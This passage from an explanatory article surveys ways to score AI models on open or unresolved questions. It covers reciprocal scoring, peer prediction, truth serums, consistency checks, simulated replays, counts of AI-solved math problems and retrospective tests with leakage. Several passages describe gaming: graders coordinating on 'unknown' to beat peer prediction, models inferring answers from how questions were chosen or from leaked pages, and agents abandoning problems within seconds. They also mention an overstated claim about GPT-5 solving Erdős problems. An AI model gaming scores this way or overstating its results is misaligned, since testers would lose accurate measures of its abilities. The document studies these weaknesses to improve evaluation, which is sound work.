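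The second experiment did use two such groups, each with about a dozen skilled forecasters. Over two weeks in summer 2020, they estimated US COVID-19 deaths with no new policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The two groups ranked the policies by expected lives saved in 2020 in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save more than 40,000 lives.

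Nobody can check that number, but the forecasts of total deaths can be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000, which was still within the range the forecasters considered plausible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement on policies did not guarantee that they understood the pandemic. When the organisers asked afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although usually not very different from it.

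### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Rewards for accuracy work especially badly for questions about human extinction, because nobody would survive to be rewarded for predicting it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (March 2022), proposed adding reciprocal scoring to forecasting tournaments on such risks. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. For long-run questions, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what other participants would say. The organisers could score the predictions about other participants without waiting until 2050 or 2100.

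After months of debate, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among the superforecasters and 6% among the experts. Because the tournament asked separately for people's own probabilities and their predictions of the superforecasters' answer, an expert who believed 6% could say so, predict 1% for the superforecasters, and get a good score for the prediction. If the tournament had asked for only one number and scored it against the superforecasters, that expert would have scored best by writing 1%.

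But a good score doesn't show whether a forecaster understands the risk, only that they understand the other group. When two groups still disagree by a factor of six, at least one is badly wrong, and reciprocal scoring can't show which. Karger and colleagues say the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to the next one to five years, though they think these would still be worth having.

### Peer prediction, truth serums and markets

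Other methods try to reward honesty without a trusted reference group. The simplest rewards people for giving the same answer as another player, but this can discourage them from giving the most precise answer they know. In Lehmann's example, somebody who recognises an animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx has a better chance of being rewarded for writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

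Peer prediction improves on this by using each answer to predict another respondent's. Suppose several models grade proposed solutions, and everyone agrees that 20% are right and that a careful grader approves 80% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a grader who approves a solution should expect a 57% chance that another careful grader approves it, and one who rejects it should expect a 14% chance. The tester converts each verdict into the matching probability and computes its Brier score against the other grader's verdict. A grader who thinks a solution is right can expect a score of 0.25 for approving it and 0.43 for rejecting it. Lower Brier scores are better, so the grader does better by reporting its honest verdict.

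This works only if the tester knows these percentages, the graders' errors are independent and the other graders are honest. If all the graders reject everything, each scores about 0.02, which is better than the honest graders' average of 0.15. A group of models could therefore get excellent scores by always answering "unknown". In one experiment that Lehmann describes, participants soon exploited this weakness by coordinating on dishonest reports that paid better, while a group with a fixed payment was more honest.

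The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need for the tester to know the percentages. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Besides rewarding good predictions, it gives each answer a bonus of

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{share that people predicted}}\right).$$

If 30% of a group of mathematicians say that an open conjecture is false, but the group predicted that only 10% would, "false" scores ln 3 (about 1.10) and "true" scores ln(70/90) (about −0.25). The method uses a geometric average of the group's predictions. A minority answer can therefore score higher, but only if more people give it than the group predicted. A single dissenter among 100 people gets no bonus if the group predicted 1%.

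The truth serum rewards honesty only if the group is large, its members start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and everyone else is honest. Lehmann thinks that people's starting beliefs often differ in practice. Most experiments on the truth serum didn't test its incentives, because they only told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Simply telling people so worked well. In one study, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty would pay.

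In a self-resolving prediction market, a late forecast replaces the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts. After each new forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a payment for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the final one. If somebody moves the forecast from $q$ to $f$ and the final forecast is $r$, the payment is

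$$r\ln\frac{f}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-q}.$$

A forecaster who moves the market's forecast from 20% to 40% gains 0.20 if the market closes at 50%, but loses 0.14 if it closes at 15%. If everyone just repeats 20%, no one gains anything, so there is no reward for agreeing on a meaningless answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Each possible piece of evidence must also lead to a different belief, and enough informed people must take part that the last one knows much more than the first. Earlier experiments with simpler markets of this kind are hard to interpret. In one experiment, these markets predicted the contents of an urn as well as an ordinary market did, but Lehmann reports that very few participants passed the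 comprehension test.

These proofs are about incentives, which matter if a developer trains a model on the scores. A tester scoring a finished model's stored forecasts mainly needs to know whether better forecasts get better scores. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) studied this question for students who grade one another's work, using simulations and real grades, in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*. Standard peer-prediction methods were mostly poor measures of how well a student graded, and the methods that measured it best were the easiest to game. Adding a statistical model of the graders sometimes made the scores both more accurate and harder to game.

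### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency checks don't require other forecasters. If a model gives a 50% chance that somebody will settle a conjecture by 2030 and a 60% chance that nobody will, the probabilities add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If the model traded at those odds, anyone could sell it a 50-cent contract that pays $1 if the conjecture is settled by then and a 60-cent contract that pays $1 if it isn't, and make 10 cents either way.

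Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such checks. One requires that an event isn't less likely than another event that implies it, so a proof by 2030 can't be less likely than a proof by 2027. To measure how serious a contradiction is, they calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model in a market with logarithmic payments. For an event with probability $a$ and its negation with probability $b$, this is

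$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a $V$ of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their $V$ is about 0.057 because errors near 0% or 100% count more.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on questions from forecasting sites and questions based on news articles. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. Testers can therefore get some information about long-range forecasts immediately, and the researchers released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

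It is easy to see why some checks are weak. A program that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional one, which requires that

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B),$$

because half of 50% is 25%. But passing this check doesn't make a model right either. The last section's two models, which put the chance that the Riemann hypothesis is true at 95% and 50%, could both pass it.

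Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a model's forecasts until they satisfy chosen consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks but not on others, and they were no more accurate as measured by Brier score. Consistency is therefore more useful for testing a model than as a training target.

### Replaying a simulated world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) also avoids the wait for outcomes, by asking about simulated worlds whose future a computer can produce in minutes. It starts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast, for instance, how many cities a civilisation would have later. The researchers then continued the game once and scored the forecasts.

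A fuller version of *ForecastBench-Sim* by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) adds a city simulator and an epidemic simulator, and replays each situation 1,000 times with different random events. If an event happens in 300 of the replays, its true probability is close to 30%, and a forecast of 40% scores $(0.40-0.30)^2 = 0.01$. Events with a true probability of 5% or less get a logarithmic score instead. These scores depend very little on luck, unlike a score based on one outcome. Running the same epidemic with and without a vaccine also makes it possible to answer "what if" questions like the one about masks.

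Replays are especially useful for rare events, which seldom occur during real tournaments. In the city simulator, the researchers asked 24 models about 940 events whose true probabilities were at most 5% and averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so every model overestimated these risks on average.

How much this says about real forecasting is less clear. The table shows how well the models' scores agree with their scores on three tests that use real events, before and after adjusting for general ability on other AI benchmarks:

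| Test | Correlation | Correlation after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

All three adjusted figures have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the high correlations could mostly reflect capable models doing well on everything. The weak agreement with ForecastBench is also a concern, although the first version found a slightly higher correlation, 0.43, over 30 models.

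Some of the models' errors may also be unavoidable, because the models are given only a report, while the replays start from the full state of the simulation. But in the epidemic simulator without a vaccine, standard equations that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 models, so better forecasts were possible.

### Shared mistakes and lone dissenters

The simulations also showed that many models set their upper estimates too low. For each quantity, the models gave a value that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested for the same mistake on historical US measles data, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' values 82% of the time. All 28 models in that comparison set their values too low. Scoring each model against the median of the others would have hidden this error, and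 a model that avoided it would have looked like an outlier.

Models can share mistakes, which is the best argument against using agreement as a substitute for truth. They learn from much of the same text, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. A reference group of people helps, but people share mistakes too, as the forecasts of COVID-19 deaths show.

Scoring against the crowd's forecast most penalizes a dissenter with better information. Suppose a model had finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 19 November and raised its forecast to 99%. Against a crowd forecast of 5%, its provisional score would have been 0.88, nearly the worst possible. ForecastBench's design would have corrected this when the question resolved, but if a question never resolves, the score is never corrected.

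Defenders can reply that such questions would otherwise go unscored, and that reciprocal scoring produced better forecasts than offering no reward for accuracy. They can also check a random sample of forecasts against the truth. Lehmann notes that forecasting honestly is still the best strategy if there is any chance of such a check. For example, if models forecast whether 100 published experiments would replicate, a tester could repeat ten of them, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. This would reward a correct dissenter and expose an error that all the models share. It doesn't work for open problems in mathematics, because nobody can solve ten of them on demand, and the ones that do get solved are probably easier than the rest.

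## How often open questions are answered and claimed answers are right

The "unknown" key marks down a model that finds the answer. Its defenders can reply that this almost never happens, and whether they are right depends on two rates. The share of open questions that people or AI systems answer each year determines how fast "unknown" entries go out of date. The share of claimed answers that are right determines how often a definite answer should score zero. These rates can be very different. If a thousand people claim to have settled a conjecture and one of them has, 99.9% of the claims are wrong, but the "unknown" entry is also out of date.

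Until recently, open questions in mathematics were answered so rarely, and claimed answers were wrong so often, that "unknown" was the safer answer. Open questions are now answered often enough that the first reason no longer holds, and how likely a claimed answer is to be right now depends heavily on who is making the claim.

### Binder's count of famous problems

Binder wanted to separate problems like the Riemann hypothesis from problems that hardly anyone had looked at. Binder measured how often each problem is mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, then ranked the problems for each year since 1975 and marked when problems were solved.

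The 32 of the top 100 that fell in the past six months outnumber all those that fell from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008. The count also covers less famous problems, down to rank 300:

| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Rate per year | Resolved since May 2026 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
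| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The recent rates extrapolate from about half a year, so the 95% means only that five of the ten most-mentioned problems have been solved since May. The change still matters a lot for an answer key, because half of its "unknown" entries would be wrong after about 11 months at the recent rate for the top 100, compared with about 70 years at 1% a year.

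Binder acknowledges that some of the 32 proofs may turn out to be flawed. But even if half of them failed, 16 in six months would be four times the old record for a full year. A more serious limit is that ranking problems by mentions favours those with well-known names, which AI companies have an obvious reason to try first. Binder suggests that extra effort, or luck, may explain the five in the top ten. The recent pace may also not last, because the companies have probably tried their models on most of the famous problems by now, and those still unsolved are likely to be harder.

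Binder counted only solved problems, so the figures don't show how often a model succeeds when it tries a famous problem, or how many false proofs people posted alongside the 32. About a third of the AI results in the top 300 were disproofs, the same share as for human results over the past decade, so a model that guessed "true" for every conjecture would often have been wrong.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

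Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many attempts failed. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

The October release did include a total. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. These numbers give several different rates:

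| Numbers | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 372 of about 4,000 problems | 9% | problems with a published result, including partial ones |
| about 234 of about 4,000 problems | 6% | problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully |
| 3 of 722 manuscripts | 0.4% | manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day |
| about 325 of 722 manuscripts | 45% | manuscripts with some Lean code |

The first two are success rates per problem, for problems that OpenAI picked and mostly with modest effort, so they aren't estimates for open problems in general. They also don't give the chance that the model is right when it claims to have a proof, because the totals don't show how it responded to the other 3,600 or so problems. If it confidently "proved" all of those too and OpenAI discarded the failures, at most 9% of its claims were right, but if it said it couldn't solve them, nearly all of its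 claims may have been right. An "unknown" key is meant to distinguish these two kinds of model, which OpenAI's totals can't do.

The 0.4% is a minimum error rate for the published manuscripts, because the three withdrawals came a day after release, too soon for anyone to have read all 722. All three came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

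None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but having some Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 290 theorems in the release that come with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

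If those are all right and every other unwithdrawn manuscript is in doubt, the share of correct results is between about 42% and 99.6%. The true share is probably much closer to the top of that range, since the number of withdrawals was still three when Xena's post appeared five weeks later. But mathematicians will need months to read everything, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

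Even 42% would be far higher than the rate for most claimed proofs. The Sociable reports that in the First Proof trial early this year, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct. In the October round, on different problems, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right. People with little mathematical training are also posting 100- to 200-page proofs that an AI wrote and checked and that no human has read. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, calls this a huge challenge. A tester who assumes that a definite answer to an open question is a bluff will still be right about most claims and most models, but will be wrong more and more often about the best models.

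### What "open" means in a list

A question listed as unknown may also have been answered already. In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem that Bloom's website listed as open, and it cited a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to search for more. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they list ten problems marked open that already had published solutions, and ten others with partial progress that the website hadn't recorded.

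That was a useful result, but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he personally was unaware of a paper that solved the problem, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports. The OpenAI researchers retracted or amended their claims, according to The Decoder.

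Bloom maintains his list carefully, and at the end of October 2025 it still had 685 open problems. Ten wrong labels would be about 1.4% of the open entries, and those are only the ones two people found with one model. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems from the list. Quanta Magazine counted four problems that the team solved and nine more for which it found forgotten solutions, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. A tester who had copied "unknown" from the list for those 700 problems would therefore have started with at least eight wrong labels, more than the four or five that the system's own proofs made wrong.

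*From Solvers to Research* also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and results from literature searches, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

Even people who were trying to avoid this mistake have made it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced what he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Another "open" problem turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

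*From Solvers to Research* lists 57 Erdős problems on which AI worked largely alone and nobody has identified comparable earlier work, and 24 on which somebody later found such work. This suggests that about 30% of the apparently new results had a precedent, although comparable work isn't always a full solution. The true share could be higher, because searches can miss earlier work.

These errors also distort estimates of how fast problems are being solved. From the end of October 2025 to early August 2026, the number of solved problems on Bloom's list rose from about 420 to 565, or 16 a month. From January 2024 to August 2025, between five and six a month were marked as newly solved. But some of those changes recorded proofs that were years old, and Bloom kept adding problems. The dates show when the database was updated rather than when each solution was found, as *Erdős problems in the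 AI era* notes about its own chart of the list.

Lists can also make the opposite mistake. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open and recently solved problems, dropped one item because its answer was already in the literature, and another after an audit found a fault in the group (an algebraic structure) constructed in the supposed solution. A tester who had changed "unknown" to the published answer for the second item would have replaced a correct entry with an unsupported one.

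All this weakens the defence of the "unknown" key, because a model that has merely read the right paper is marked wrong for knowing the answer. Testers can fix this by having both a model and a specialist search for earlier solutions before they write "unknown", and by recording who searched and when. Many lists lack this information. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has separately dated status notes for only 148 of its 500 entries.

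### Questions that are half answered

A question's status can also change in part. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. One of the Millennium Problems is to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions as a well-defined mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning that its particles cannot have a mass below some positive minimum.

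On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of existence. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November and published its assessment as *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The mass gap was still open in late November, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The right entry in an answer key therefore depends on which part the item asks about:

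| Question | September 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theory exist in four dimensions? | unknown | yes |
| Does it have a mass gap? | unknown | unknown |
| Are both true? | unknown | unknown |

The entry for the combined question hasn't changed, but it is now right only because the mass gap is still unproven. The best possible answer is "The theory exists, but nobody has proved the mass gap", and a grader looking for "unknown" might well mark it wrong.

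Many open problems are partly solved. ProofAtlas labels 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved, and 238 as simply open. The Riemann hypothesis was also partly solved for six weeks this autumn. In October, OpenAI's release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. "Unknown" was still the right entry for the hypothesis, but a question about zeros with real part above 7/8 had a definite answer.

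Testers can handle this by storing each part as a separate item. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, gives the example of Hadamard matrices (the grids of 1s and −1s). A tester can state the general conjecture for every order $4k$, the solved cases up to $k = 166$, and the first open case, $k = 167$. That last case, order 668, was solved in August, so only one entry needed to change. The solved cases also help catch mistakes in the wording, because if somebody disproves a case known to be true, the Lean definitions are probably wrong.

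### Biology, history and philosophy

Nobody seems to have made a count like Binder's for other subjects, and there are good reasons to expect different results. A mathematical proof can settle a question in one evening, and a model can write one without running experiments. Biology questions usually need experiments, which take months and can mislead.

The closest data are about claims in published research. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, report that scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 6, or 11%. In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Of the original studies, 97% reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original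 was wrong, but these results suggest that a tester in either field should be slow to replace "unknown" with the conclusion of a single new paper. They also suggest that many definite entries in answer keys are less certain than they look.

Scientific questions often have no clear date on which "unknown" stops being the correct answer. In 2005 *Science* included "Can we predict how proteins will fold?" in a list of 125 big unanswered questions. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the final shapes of many proteins very accurately, but it didn't explain how a protein gets into that shape. A biologist could reasonably answer the question with "yes", "mostly" or "not yet".

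In history, answering an open question often depends on whether the evidence survives. Nobody knew where HMS Terror, a ship from John Franklin's lost Arctic expedition, had sunk until searchers found it in 2016, about 168 years after its crew abandoned it. A model couldn't have settled that question by reasoning, so before 2016 a tester could safely have treated any precise location as a guess. A model might do better when the evidence is in an archive but nobody has read it, much as GPT-5 did with the Erdős papers, but there are no figures on how often that happens.

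Philosophical questions are the most stable items for the "unknown" key, because disputes about them can last for centuries, but "unknown" doesn't describe them very well. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 59% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Another 19% thought that we have free will and that it isn't compatible with determinism, and 11% thought that we have none. A key that accepted only "unknown" would mark nearly nine in ten of these philosophers wrong, even though they can give arguments for their views and aren't making up facts.

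## Testing models on questions answered after their training

Once an open question has been answered, a model can get it right by recalling the answer. Retrospective tests therefore use a model whose training ended before the question was answered. Unless someone gives it later information, the model has no more to go on than people had at the time. Researchers pick a past date, pose the question as it stood then, give the model only evidence from before that date, and grade its response against the later answer. They can score the response immediately, and they know that the question has an answer. Such a test can measure discovery, but if the solution reaches the model, the test measures recall or search instead.

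### Problems solved in 2026

*OpenFrontiers* includes a retrospective mathematics test with 110 problems that people or AI systems answered between January and September 2026 and 90 that were still open. The model must submit a Lean proof that two independent checkers accept.

Restoring a question to its earlier state means removing traces of the answer. The public files for at least 35 of the answered problems already recorded the answer, so the researchers withheld those files from the models. They also rewrote comments that hinted at the answer, which appeared in 47 files, and turned titles that stated a result back into questions. Including open problems also helps a little, because a model that knew every problem on the list had been solved would know that a proof or disproof of each one could be found.

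For 55 of the 110 problems, the solvers credit an AI system with the key mathematics. They name OpenAI's models for 46, Anthropic's for 5, Google's for 4 and Harmonic's for 3 (they name more than one for some problems).

### Why related models must be excluded

A tester has to leave out any problem whose solution appeared before the model's training ended, because the model may have been trained on it. This isn't enough when an AI system found the solution, because a company may train a new model on its older models' work before publishing it.

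Models related to the one that first solved a problem also have an advantage that doesn't depend on memory. Suppose two companies' models can each solve 10 of 100 open problems, with no overlap. If only the first company tries the problems and publishes its 10 solutions, its model will solve all the problems in a retrospective test built from those 10, and the equally able rival will solve none. Four of the problems in *OpenFrontiers* are Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's experiments. If another OpenAI model solved them, that would mostly show that OpenAI's models can do what one of them had already done.

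*OpenFrontiers* therefore doesn't test a model on problems whose key mathematics came from the same company's models. Under this rule, it would not test any Claude model on the Riemann hypothesis, but it could test a GPT model trained until June 2026.

Like FrontierMath's attribution labels, the rule depends on how solvers describe their own work. For 36 problems, the solvers disclosed some help from AI but credited the solution to people, so these problems stay eligible for every company's models. For the other 19, the solvers disclosed no AI use, but they may have used it without saying so.

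### What seven agents rediscovered

The researchers tested seven agents (models that can run programs and use other tools) on 40 answered problems and 10 open ones. The agents had up to three hours for each problem under three conditions: no retrieval, search limited to material from before 6 January 2026 (a week before the earliest solution), and the live web.

The table gives the number of answered problems that each agent solved. "Continued" means that a program restarted the agent when it stopped early. The last column counts only the problems that were eligible for that model, again without retrieval and with restarts:

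| Model | No retrieval | No retrieval, continued | Live web, continued | Eligible problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 7 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

Without retrieval, the agents solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 problems, and with the live web they solved up to 27. Agents with the live web had 181 successes, counting runs with and without restarts, and in 167 of these the agent had fetched a published solution. Fetching a solution doesn't prove that the agent needed it, but the results for Erdős problem 152 are hard to explain any other way. A Lean proof of it has been public since April. The agents failed in all 28 attempts without the live web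 and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or a forum thread that links to the proof.

Searching older material made little difference. The agents succeeded 25 times with it and 28 times with no retrieval. Of these 53 successes, 44 were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems that the researchers rated most important, and only once.

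The exclusions didn't lower GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate. It solved 4 of its 15 eligible problems (27%) and 3 of the 25 excluded ones (12%), so there is no sign that it remembered solutions by related models. But the exclusions make it hard to compare models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of 30 problems, a much lower rate than GPT-6.1 Sol's 4 of 15, but Claude's 30 include 17 that OpenAI's models had solved, and GPT-6.1 Sol's 15 include none of those.

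OpenAI's models had already supplied the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 problems, perhaps with much more computing, so these scores don't show the limits of AI. They also don't measure how often the agents would solve problems that are still open, which are probably harder.

In three runs with live web access, the checkers also accepted a proof of a problem listed as open. *OpenFrontiers* reports that no agent solved an open problem that had no published solution, so someone had apparently already solved at least one of the ten problems listed as open, and the researchers did not notice in time.

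### Agents that stop early

Without restarts, the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI gave up on most problems within minutes, though they had three hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5's median attempt lasted about 20 seconds, and GPT-6.1 Sol's lasted three or four minutes. The freely downloadable models worked longer, with medians ranging from about 14 minutes for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the live web to the full three hours for Qwen3.8-27B.

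When an agent stopped early in the "continued" runs, a program resumed the session with a message that gave the remaining time and suggested work to try. Without retrieval, GPT-6.1 Sol solved five more problems with these restarts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 four more and GPT-6 Luna two more. The restarts barely helped the other agents, and GLM-5.3 went from two successes to none. Even with restarts, 41 of Claude's 50 attempts stalled, and the agent typically repeated that it could make no progress.

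A score of zero can therefore mean that an agent hardly tried. But the restarts also gave the agents far more computing time. GPT-6.1 Sol's median attempt lengthened from 3 minutes to the full 180, so the extra time may explain much of its gain.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Retrospective tests are even more useful in forecasting, where the alternative is a live tournament that takes months. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) call the method "pastcasting". They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. For each question, they stored tens of thousands of web pages so that an agent could research it as if it were still open.

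With the third edition of this test, FutureSearch can change its agent and have about 1,900 graded forecasts within hours, for roughly $2,000. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports a lead of 0.010 in average score over the best single model, with a margin of error of about ±0.003. With only the 99 questions in Metaculus's spring comparison, the margin would be about ±0.013, too wide to detect that lead.

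A tester can also repeat a retrospective test with one thing changed. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same research summaries and instructions that Gemini 3.0 Pro had used, and the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. A tester can't make this comparison with a live test once the older model's questions have resolved.

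When each model did its own research, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.143 (lower is better). When both worked from the same prepared summaries, Gemini scored 0.141 and Claude 0.153. So Claude's lead seems to have come from finding better evidence rather than from weighing it better.

### How later information leaks in

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question somebody could have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test written in 2025 could include it because she had died in 2022, so the answer was known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A model that knew it was taking a retrospective test in 2025 could therefore work out that the answer must be "no".

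The question "Will the Riemann hypothesis be proved by 31 December 2026?" would have the same fault in a retrospective set made in early December 2026, because only a "yes" can be certain before the deadline. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if the tester could have confirmed its answer by now, whatever that answer turned out to be.

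Questions written from later news reports can also give away their answers. One dataset included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question suggests that it happened. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they admit the estimate is subjective.

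Search engines leak information too, even when a tester restricts them by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting each search to pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. For 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave the answer outright.

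In one of their examples, a question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help, because one page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A missing event can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which helped to answer a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

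El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than always saying 50%. When it read only the pages with major leaks, about five per question, its score was 0.108. This gap probably exaggerates the effect on an ordinary test, where an agent would read the leaked pages among dozens of clean ones and many questions have no page that gives the answer. But it is more than ten times the difference between the two Gemini versions.

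The order of search results can leak information about later events even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high. The institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic, and today's search rankings reflect that. A filter that checks pages one at a time can't remove this clue.

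A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November 2023. It may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Testing on questions answered after the model's release date is safer, provided that the developer hasn't since updated the model or its instructions.

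### Closing the leaks

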